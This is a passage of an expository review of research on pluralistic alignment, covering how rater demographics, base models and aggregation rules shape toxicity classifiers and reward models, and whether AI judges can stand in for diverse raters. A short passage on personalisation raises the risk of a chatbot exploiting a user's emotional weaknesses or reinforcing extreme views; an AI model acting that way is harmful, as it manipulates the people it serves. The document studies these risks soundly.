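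The best pool of raters also depended on the test. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, the LGBTQ model had a ROC AUC of 0.79, the control model 0.75 and the African American model 0.71. On ordinary news comments the order was reversed, with the African American model at 0.91, the control model at 0.90 and the LGBTQ model at 0.87. Other raters supplied the correct answers for both tests, so a model could score lower because it had accurately learned its own pool's view.

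Labels from one group of raters didn't always help the model with comments about another group. The control model had some trouble telling harmless comments containing words such as "gay", "queer" or "Muslim" from toxic comments without them. LGBTQ raters' labels reduced this problem for all three words, while African American raters' labels reduced it for "Muslim" but made it worse for "gay" and "queer". However, there was only one model per pool, and two models trained on random halves of the control pool would also have differed somewhat.

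### Training chatbots on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with chatbot replies in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with about three people rating each pair.

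All the prompts concerned gender, and all the replies came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B, a model without safety filters. To get a range of views, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. The results may not carry over to other subjects or to the milder replies of a commercial chatbot.

The table shows the significant differences between groups of raters. An odds ratio above 1 means that the first group was more likely to agree that a reply had the quality.

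| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxic | 0.82 |
| Men with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 |
| Black with white participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 |
| Black with white participants | Sensitive | 1.58 |
| Aged 51 to 60 with aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 |

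Ali and colleagues describe the first row as men rating replies "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread. Participants had said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a reply was toxic. For the regression, the researchers reduced the five answers to disagree, neutral and agree, and fitted a model of the form

log(P(answer above k) / P(answer at or below k)) = β × male + other terms − cₖ

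Here k is either "disagree" or "neutral", and cₖ sets how common each answer is overall. The other terms include the participant's age, politics, ethnicity, country and general strictness. The estimate for β was −0.197, and exp(−0.197) is 0.82, so men's odds of giving a higher answer were 18% lower than women's. If 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would, and if 20% of women agreed, about 17% of those men would.

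People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants, 0.38 among men and among women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. So a model trained on one group's ratings does not learn a view the whole group shares.

The researchers trained the chatbots with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly, without a reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces a reply's reward score with the log of its probability under the model being trained, minus the log of its probability under the starting model. Training therefore makes the higher-rated reply more likely relative to the lower-rated one.

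Researchers trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware replies by 5.0 percentage points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7 points.

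The last two results seem odd, because conservative and Black participants had been more likely to call replies emotionally aware. A likely explanation is that these participants approved of some replies that GPT-4o-mini would score lower, and models trained on their ratings learned to write more of them. The "gain" from liberal or white raters would then reflect a standard closer to GPT-4o-mini's. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 50 replies and agreed 85% of the time, but Black or conservative participants might have ranked the trained models differently.

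The comparison of Black and white raters also used little data. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Nearly half of all participants lived in Germany, and if that share was much higher among white participants than Black participants, country could explain part of the difference.

### Whose ratings, or how they are combined?

Ali and colleagues also varied the technical choices while using everyone's ratings, which gives a comparison for the effect of changing the raters. The table shows how much each choice changed the toxicity score.

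| Models compared | Difference in toxicity, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 3.4 |
| Five-point scale or yes/no | 4.4 |
| All ratings or majority vote | 8.4 |
| DPO or GRPO | 13.9 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 20.3 |
| All ratings or no training | 24.2 |

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Choosing between GRPO and DPO made about four times as much difference as choosing between men's and women's ratings. But men and women disagreed only slightly, so choosing between raters with opposing attitudes, for example on the racist beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured, might make a larger difference.

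The claim that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority vote comes from the third row, where training on all ratings cut toxicity by 24.2 points and training on the majority vote cut it by 15.8. Keeping every rating also leaves more data, with 5,475 toxicity ratings compared to 1,761 majority labels. The paper doesn't say how many training pairs each method produced.

The amount of data doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers averaged the ratings, again leaving one label per reply, toxicity still fell by 22.9 points, nearly as much as with all the ratings. Preserving disagreement can't be the main reason either, because averaging erases it.

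The more likely cause is majority vote itself, which works badly with three raters and five possible answers. Ratings of 1, 2 and 5, for example, have no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which is equivalent to picking one rater at random. Picking a random rater for every reply did almost as well as majority vote, with a fall of 14.6 points.

Training on unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by only 3.9 points, probably because it left so little data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, so only about 260 would have remained. The yes/no scale also lost data, though less, because the researchers dropped every neutral rating to create it.

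### Comparing reward models with survey answers

Developers often download someone else's reward model without knowing much about its raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions such models match. It compared seven open reward models with OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, and with PRISM, a collection of 27,172 exchanges in which people gave feedback on language models' replies. PRISM also includes nine facts about each person, such as age, religion and education, so researchers can compare a model's scores with the choices of particular groups.

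A reward model doesn't answer questions, so Elle had each one score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

share for answer c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

For each question, a model's alignment with a group is 1 minus the distance between these shares and the group's real answers, where the distance is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The overall score is the average over all questions, and a perfect match scores 1. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents taken together ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for Pythia-7B.

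The conversion is partly justified because, with two answers, softmax is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula, so it gives the share of raters who should prefer each one. But it predicts what people want a chatbot to say, which may differ from their own views. A rater with firm views on abortion may still prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides.

A bigger problem is that the measure favours reward models with small score gaps. Suppose 60% of a group chooses answer A and 40% chooses B. A reward model that gives both answers the same score implies a 50/50 split, and its alignment on the PRISM measure is 0.91. If another model's scores imply that 95% would choose A, its alignment is only 0.63, even though it correctly ranks A above B. A score like Pythia-7B's could therefore come from a model that accurately predicts its respondents' preferences or from one that barely distinguishes between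 the answers.

Elle puts more weight on which groups each model matches best, arguing that only the ranking of answers matters when a reward model trains a chatbot. That isn't quite right, because under a KL penalty the size of the gap between two answers' scores determines how far the chatbot moves. The rankings of groups were fairly similar across the seven models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). On the whole, the models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

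Small score gaps could also produce this pattern. A model that scores all the answers about equally will seem closest to the most evenly divided groups, whatever their opinions, so several such models would rank the groups in the same order. This would fit the finding that the models matched people with more extreme political ideologies relatively badly, if those people tend to answer alike. Comparing every group with a hypothetical model that scores all answers the same would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

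Elle also tested whether adding information about a group to the prompt would move the scores towards that group's opinions. One version described the person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third included a survey question about the trait with its answer. None reliably improved the match, and most models did better without the extra text.

In a separate test, reward models scored completions that repeated a stereotype, contradicted it or made no sense. For a sentence about an Arab man, one completion said he was probably a terrorist, another said he was a pacifist, and the third was about a dog. UltraRM and LLM-Blender gave the stereotype the top score more often than the alternatives, while several other models showed no clear pattern. A developer who picks one of these models for its general quality could therefore introduce a stereotype into the trained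 model without noticing.

### Raters, instructions or the base model?

Goyal et al. and Ali et al. changed the raters while keeping the base model the same, so their experiments can isolate the raters' effect. Comparing Elle's seven models can't do this, because they differ in base model, preference data and training method. One of them, Starling, was trained on AI feedback, so its leanings can't have come directly from human raters.

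Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how the base model influences a reward model. They started with ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In an earlier study that used this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

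The same pattern held across 54 versions of the question in the new study. Llama-based models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". Of the ten top-scoring answers for Gemma-based models, an average of five were about relationships and none were about individual goals. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about individual goals.

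The difference was already there in the original Llama and Gemma language models, before anyone had trained them as reward models. To measure it, Christian and colleagues turned the KL-penalty formula around. If training with a reward changes one model into another, the reward for a reply y can be recovered from the two models' probabilities:

reward(y) = λ × log(P_after(y) / P_before(y)) + constant

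With Gemma as the "before" model and Llama as the "after" model, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. After the researchers reduced the influence of very improbable words, "Freedom" ranked at the top and "Love" near the bottom. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from the two base models, using the same preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start. As training continued, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families", so the shared data did narrow the gap. But with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap stopped shrinking a third of the way through training and never closed.

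It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. OpenAI's data for InstructGPT would exceed that, since 33,000 prompts with at least four ranked outputs each give at least 198,000 pairs, though pairs from the same prompt overlap. More data may not always be enough, since a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two models from another research group differed after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

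These results show that the same raters can produce reward models with different values. The results are about single words and two broad themes, so they don't show how much the base model affects judgments of harm. Christian and colleagues think that preference training deals effectively with harmful content.

The instructions given to raters probably matter a lot too, but the evidence is less direct. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, the reward model trained on choices of the more helpful reply preferred harmful replies far more often than the one trained on choices of the more harmless reply. That gap was much larger than any average difference between demographic groups in Ali and colleagues' study. But the two sets of choices may also have contained different prompts. A cleaner test would give the same raters the same replies under two sets of instructions and train a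 reward model on each set of labels.

### The same reply, scored differently for different users

A reward model can reflect some raters' views more than others' and still treat all users alike. Suppose it gives the password joke a low score because its raters disliked jokes about old people. It then applies the same standard to every user who asks for such a joke, even if many of them disagree with that standard. The model has a different problem if the joke's score changes when the prompt mentions that the user is a woman.

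Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested a Skywork reward model for the second problem. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was described as black or white, or as female or male. They used 1,737 pairs where they judged that the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored each reply under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only replies that contained no words about race or gender, so the same text was scored both times.

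The reply scored higher under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. This apparent discrimination may have no effect on training. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on gaps between replies to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt does not change the loss. GRPO also compares replies only within a prompt.

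The part that does matter appears when the replies are separated by the prompt they were written for. Replies written for the male prompt scored 0.379 higher under that prompt than under the female one. For replies written for the female prompt, the difference was only 0.088. These figures combine a general advantage for the male prompt with a bonus that a reply gets under the prompt it was written for:

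general advantage = (0.379 + 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.23

own-prompt bonus = (0.379 − 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.15

The bonus for race was about 0.09. A bonus like this can change which reply scores highest for each group, so training can teach a chatbot to answer men and women differently even when they ask the same question.

Demir and colleagues checked this by training a small Qwen model against the reward model. Its replies became more helpful but less consistent across race and gender. For example, AI judges found more unrequested comments about the user's identity and more changes in tone or advice. The best of four remedies swapped words such as "she" and "he" in the replies, scored both groups' replies under the same prompt, and penalised any remaining gap. With this remedy, the differences still grew, but more slowly.

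The study tested only one reward model, so it is unclear whether the raters or the base model caused the own-prompt bonus. The study also relied on a contestable judgment about when identity should matter. Another 379 pairs needed different answers, for instance because the user's sex changed a health risk, and for 466 more, either the same answer or different answers seemed reasonable.

Recruiting a more diverse pool of raters could change the standard that a reward model applies to everyone, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the own-prompt bonus. To detect that bonus, a developer has to change the user's identity in the prompt, keep the replies the same, and check whether the reward model ranks them differently.

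## Can training preserve disagreement, and who then decides?

Researchers have several ways to train a model on raters' disagreement instead of discarding it, and some of the resulting models predict individual raters' judgments much better than a standard classifier does. But these methods don't determine what a chatbot should do with a disputed reply. The developer has to add a rule for that, and depending on the rule, the same predictions can lead the chatbot to tell a joke or withhold it.

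Suppose 70% of raters accept the joke about a grandfather's dementia as a reply to someone who wants a joke about old people, and 30% find it harmful. Suppose also that a fifth of the raters are over 60, and that 70% of these older raters find the joke harmful, compared with 20% of younger raters. Researchers usually find smaller gaps between age groups, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.

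### Soft labels and separate predictions for each rater

The simplest method is to train on soft labels, which pushes the model's prediction towards the share of raters who called an item harmful. A well-trained model should therefore predict that about 30% of raters would object to the dementia joke. The method needs only a few labels per item, though each soft label is then rough. For example, about 34% of three-person panels would contain nobody who objects to the joke. According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), Fornaciari and colleagues found that having a model predict soft labels as a side task improved its main predictions, even for tagging parts of speech, which is much less subjective.

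A soft label records how many people object but not who they are. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept each rater's labels separate. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels per post. One BERT model converted each post into a list of numbers, and 18 final layers, one for each rater, predicted that rater's label from those numbers. Each final layer learned only from its own rater's labels, while the shared BERT model learned from everyone's. For a new post, the system predicted all 18 labels and then took a majority vote.

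Delaying the vote helped a little. This model's F1 score, which balances missed hate speech against false alarms, was 59.5 out of 100 for predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. Its training took about two minutes longer. Eighteen fully separate models scored 53.5, probably because each learned from just one person's labels.

The separate predictions also indicate how divided raters are likely to be. If a share p of the predictions are "hateful", their variance is p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25. The variance averaged 0.05 when the majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. It was higher for hate speech the model had missed (0.14) than for posts it had correctly passed (0.04). Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues therefore suggest sending uncertain posts to a human moderator, or treating an uncertain "not hateful" as "hateful".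 The variance for the dementia joke is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A majority vote would accept the joke, but a rule that treats uncertain cases as harmful would block it.

This method needs many labels from each rater, and the Gab raters supplied about 4,800 each. It beat majority-vote training on only two of six emotions when tested on Reddit posts labelled by 82 people. It did better on four of the six after the researchers left out 29 people with few labels, although the ranges of scores largely overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. This predicted labels better than either majority-vote training or separate models for each rater, and took less training than the separate models. But a rater whose views match nobody else's still has to be put in a group.

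### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose whose predicted labels count. Their model predicts how toxic a particular person would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, using the comment's text and the person's demographic groups and ratings of other comments. They trained it on the comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*.

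The developer specifies who should sit in each seat of a jury, usually of 12 people, such as a Black woman or a conservative. The software randomly picks raters who fit, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how many juries would have decided otherwise. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

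If jurors vote yes or no on the dementia joke, the verdict depends on how many seats go to people over 60:

| Seats for people over 60 | Juries with a majority calling the joke harmful |
|---|---|
| 2 of 12 (close to their share of raters) | 2% |
| 6 of 12 | 23% |
| 9 of 12 | 61% |

Even with this large gap between age groups, giving older people half the seats doesn't change the verdict. The developer would have to give them at least nine seats to change it.

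Averaging ratings can give a minority more influence than voting does. In the toxicity experiments, a comment counted as toxic if the jury's mean rating was at least 1 ("slightly toxic"). If four of 12 jurors rate the joke 4 and the rest rate it 0, the mean is 1.33 and the joke counts as toxic. If those four rate it 2 instead, the mean is 0.67 and it doesn't.

The model's predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.87 to 0.60 for white raters. A version without information about individual raters had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using that information and not just information about their groups.

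Gordon and colleagues then had moderators from Discord and Reddit design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white jurors. On average, 13.6% of decisions differed from the standard classifier's. Some of these differences probably came from the model rather than the juries' make-up, because the researchers had changed both. The jury model was better even at predicting the average rating of ten people from the original pool, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Running the jury model with both the original mix of raters and the moderators' juries would separate the two effects.

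### Asking the people a statement targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, use a fixed rule that counts the opinions of the group a statement may harm. One model identifies that group. A second model predicts each rater's answer from the text and a short description of the rater, such as "a 55-64 year old white female" who thinks religion is very important. The system then averages the predicted answers of raters in the targeted group. For the dementia joke, it would presumably identify old people as the group and find that 70% of them object.

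On the dataset Gordon and colleagues used, this method reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. It doesn't have to link raters to their earlier answers, and it can work with little personal information. Raters' race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted their individual ratings as well as the full set of demographic questions did.

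Naming the right group is difficult, however. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the first model gave the exact list of targeted groups for 58% and at least part of it for 81%. It may also name a group that the rater data don't cover. If it named people with dementia as the joke's target, there would be no ratings from that group to average, because the dataset records raters' ages but not their illnesses.

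Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether the targeted group's opinion should take priority. They argue that stating a position openly, so that others can contest it, is better than using a majority vote that favours some people without making clear whose views it leaves out.

### Which method predicts raters best?

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on five datasets. Its own model contains small networks, called experts, and picks two or three of them for each prediction based on the text and the rater's identity and demographics. Different experts can therefore specialise in different groups' rating habits.

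It had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity comments Gordon and colleagues had used. It also did well on most groups' ratings of offensive Reddit comments, but less well on the smaller part of DICES, where demographics predict little and a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama did best. Jury learning often came second overall but did much worse on the toxicity comments, even though Gordon and colleagues had developed it on them.

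The likely reason is that many of the raters were new to the model. Xu and colleagues report that only 40% of raters in the toxicity data overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. Jury learning gets most of its advantage from a person's earlier ratings, which new raters don't have. If this explanation is right, the method suits a developer with a stable pool of raters better than one that keeps recruiting new people.

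These comparisons all use the average size of the error, which can favour a model that ignores the minority. If 70% of raters score the dementia joke 0 and 30% score it 3, predicting 0 for everyone gives an average error of 0.9. Predicting the mean score, also 0.9, for everyone gives an average error of 1.26. So a model with a low error can't necessarily identify who objects.

### Reward models that predict a spread

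An ordinary reward model gives each reply one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, in which each reply gets a range of scores to reflect differences between raters. In one version, the model predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

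where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to fit the raters' choices.

Suppose the dementia joke has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 2, while everyone scores the password joke 0. The formula then gives the 70/30 split, but it would also do so with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model needs other comparisons to estimate the spread. If the dementia joke is compared with a poor reply that everyone scores −2, the wider distribution predicts that about 6% of raters would still prefer the poor reply, and the narrower one predicts less than 1%.

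A chatbot trained on the means would favour the dementia joke. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried scoring replies by the 1st percentile of their distributions. For the dementia joke this is 1.05 − 2.33 × 2, or about −3.6, so the password joke scores higher. In this example, any percentile below the 30th also favours the password joke. The developer's choice of percentile therefore determines how small a minority can block a reply.

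They repeated their jailbreak test with these models, again training on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% |
| Probabilities for a fixed set of scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% |
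| Probabilities for a fixed set of scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% |

Using the 1st percentile lowered accuracy at judging ordinary replies by at most about two percentage points. But the disagreement in this test came from giving raters different instructions, so it may have been easier to detect than differences in values. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on real differences of opinion in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their models beat ordinary reward models by 0.16 in ROC AUC at telling pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

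### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to protect minorities without having to know which raters belong to them. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It retrains each model on its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in steps, each time aiming to raise the score of whichever group has the lowest.

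In an experiment with raters simulated by GPT-4, MaxMin sorted the two groups correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbot's answers with the original model's. In one set of tests, MaxMin's chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, on ten times as many raters from the first group as from the second, won 55.1% and 45.1%. But MaxMin had equal numbers of raters from each group. With equal numbers, the single-reward chatbot won 56% and 52%, so balanced data accounts for about half of the second group's gain. The remaining eight-point gap amounts to about four prompts, since the test had only 50.

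Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use recorded group membership instead. They add the rater's group to the prompt and modify DPO to give more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits badly. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.) In simplified form, each group's weight changes by

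new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss)

where η controls the size of the change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, then with η = 1 their weights become 0.38 and 0.62. On opinion data from groups around the world, this improved the results for the worst-fitted groups.

If a chatbot must give everyone the same reply, choosing the best outcome for the worst-off group rules out the dementia joke. Suppose again that the dementia joke is worth 1 to those who accept it and −10 to those who object, compared with the password joke. The objectors are then the worst-off group, and they do better with the password joke. The decision would be the same if they made up 1% of raters or if the dementia joke were worth only −0.1 to them. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and explore a compromise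 with ordinary training.

It is also hard to tell which group is worst off. Since only the gaps between scores matter in training, adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well but could make another group look worst off. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by comparing the groups' losses instead. But a group whose members disagree with one another will have a high loss whatever the model does. If its members split evenly on every pair, its average loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Training could keep giving such a group more weight even though no answer would suit its members better.

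### A different reply for each user

A personalised reward model avoids having to pick one reply for everybody. Gârbacea describes models that divide a reply's score into two parts:

score = part shared by all users + part specific to this user

The second part can come from a user's ratings, edits and past conversations. A developer can also personalise a chatbot without retraining it by adding the user's stated preferences to the prompt. With accurate information about its users, the chatbot would tell the dementia joke to the 70% who accept it and the password joke to everyone else. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for matching a user's writing and choices, but those gains may not carry over to judgments of harm.

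### Someone still has to choose the rule

The table shows what each method would do with the dementia joke.

| Method | Rule chosen by the developer | Does the chatbot tell the joke? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Block if over 50% object | Yes |
| Soft labels | Block if over 25% object | No |
| Separate predictions for each rater | Majority vote | Yes |
| Separate predictions for each rater | Treat uncertain cases as harmful | No |
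| Jury learning | Two of 12 seats for people over 60 | Yes |
| Jury learning | Nine of 12 seats for people over 60 | No |
| Target-group prediction | Follow most of the targeted group | No |
| Distributional reward model | Highest mean | Yes |
| Distributional reward model | Highest 1st percentile | No |
| Worst-served group | Best outcome for the worst-off group | No |
| Personalised reward model | Follow the user's own preference | To some users |

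Even a simple cut-off for soft labels involves a judgment about how much harm matters. If the joke is worth b to each person who accepts it and costs h to each person who objects, it does more good than harm on average only if the share who object is below

b / (b + h)

A 50% cut-off therefore treats the benefit to one person as equal to the harm to another, while a 25% cut-off treats the harm as three times as large. If 30% of raters object, the developer should remove the joke when the harm is more than about 2.3 times the benefit. The labels don't contain this ratio, so the developer has to choose it, and a developer who uses majority vote in effect chooses a ratio of 1.

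Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that people can challenge it. They imagine the founder of a news-sharing site inviting members to test different juries and agree on one. Four of its seats would vary with the subject, so a story about women's rights would get four more women. They also acknowledge that a company could misuse the method by choosing racist jurors, which would make the classifier racist, or by blaming the jury for an unpopular decision. They argue that responsibility should stay with the organisation that uses the classifier.

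Zhang and colleagues note that some developers may want a chatbot to refuse whenever some users think it should, or to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. But they found that the AI judges in common benchmarks pick a winning response even when people disagree about which is better, and so penalise chatbots that follow such policies. This gives developers who want high scores a reason not to adopt these policies. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed examples from the benchmarks.

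"Preserving disagreement" can mean different things. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses three aims from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views people hold. This suits a user who asks whether the dementia joke is offensive, but not one who just wants a joke. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. That makes sense for simulating a survey, but a chatbot that did this would tell the joke to a random 70% of users, including many who find it harmful. Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that somebody specifies. This is the closest of the three to choosing a jury, and it leaves open who gets to specify the perspective.

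Wu and Bodhwani also warn that correct overall percentages can hide large errors. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an answer. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. For the dementia joke, a model that predicts 30% objections in every age group would be right overall but 40 points too low for people over 60.

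### Should the answer depend on the user?

Gârbacea supports personalisation, arguing that aggregated preferences describe an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, length and technical detail gets a chatbot that suits them badly. If the chatbot adapts, that person gains and nobody else loses. A single standard may also make people's opinions more alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

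The claim that nobody loses is convincing for formality or length, but not for replies that affect people other than the user. Someone who enjoys the dementia joke may tell it at an office party to a colleague whose father has dementia. The personalised part of the score reflects only the user's preferences, not the colleague's reaction, so a joke this user accepts can still do harm.

Personalisation can also reinforce extreme views. If a user rewards racist jokes, a system that learns only from that user will produce more of them, and no other rater's objections will count against them. Gârbacea discusses related risks, including filter bubbles and systems that keep people attached to their current values by never challenging them. A system that knows a user's emotional weaknesses could also exploit them. She replies that giving everyone the majority's preferred answers is a form of manipulation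 too. This seems weak, since a chatbot that ignores someone's tastes can't target that person's weaknesses in the same way. Her proposed safeguards are more persuasive. Users would be able to inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. Independent auditors would check the system, and it would be required to show users some opposing views.

She would also limit what the chatbot can adapt. Style, tone and level of detail could vary freely, while sensitive and value-laden topics would need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from content that harms third parties would be the same for everyone. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* similarly distinguishes between objectives a system may trade off and constraints it must always meet. It argues that developers should be able to adjust the trade-offs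 while a model is in use, because they can't retrain a large model for every combination of preferences.

The difference between an objective and a constraint matters most when a user strongly wants something harmful. Suppose a reply's score is the user's enjoyment minus twice the harm, and the chatbot gives any reply that scores above zero. A reply with a harm of 4 fails if the user's enjoyment is 5 but passes if it is 9. With a fixed limit of 3 on harm, the same reply fails however much the user would enjoy it.

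Such limits are harder to set for the dementia joke than for help with a bombing, because the same raters would probably disagree about whether the joke is a matter of taste or harms third parties. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through transparent deliberation and letting people contest them, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. She doesn't specify who should take part or how they should settle a 70/30 split.

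## Can AI models stand in for a diverse panel of raters?

AI judges can estimate the average opinion of a large, familiar group about as well as a handful of human labels can. They are much worse at reproducing the differences between groups, and telling a model to answer as a member of a minority often moves its ratings further from that minority's real ones. Adding more models to a panel helps less than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

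### Why developers use AI judges

Every method of preserving disagreement needs ratings from many different people. Amin, Tian and colleagues point out in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) that recruiting people from each group is slow and costly, and sometimes impossible for small groups. An AI judge needs no recruiting and is also more consistent. In Gordon and colleagues' data, people who rated a comment twice contradicted themselves about one time in five, while a model with fixed instructions gives nearly the same answer every time.

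Some AI judges apply a policy that someone must first write. The prompt contains the text to be judged, the rules and the permitted answers. Sachdeva and Boudol, for example, gave models a definition of hate speech and ten questions about each comment, and told them to reply only with the letters of their answers.

Other judges imitate a group, a method called demographic prompting. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) described a person by attributes such as age and race and asked models how that person would rate a text. Amin and colleagues instead asked what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. This is a different task, because a group's average can be predictable even when its members' individual ratings are not.

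### Estimating an average

Amin and colleagues tested models on 120 online comments that at least 50 people from the relevant group had rated for themselves. One model's estimate of how many women would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Models also predicted a group's answer more accurately than individual people did.

The comparison makes the models look better than they are, because a few human labels are a poor estimate of a group's opinion. Suppose 30% of a group objects to the dementia joke. The expected squared error of the average of k labels is 0.3 × 0.7 / k. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 26 percentage points for three labels and 20 points for five. A model that only matches their accuracy would typically be off by just as much.

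Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, found a similar advantage in five datasets of offensive language. Labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash correlated with the pooled human labels at 0.47 to 0.85. In three of the datasets, the models agreed with the pooled label more closely than individual raters agreed with the pooled label of the other raters.

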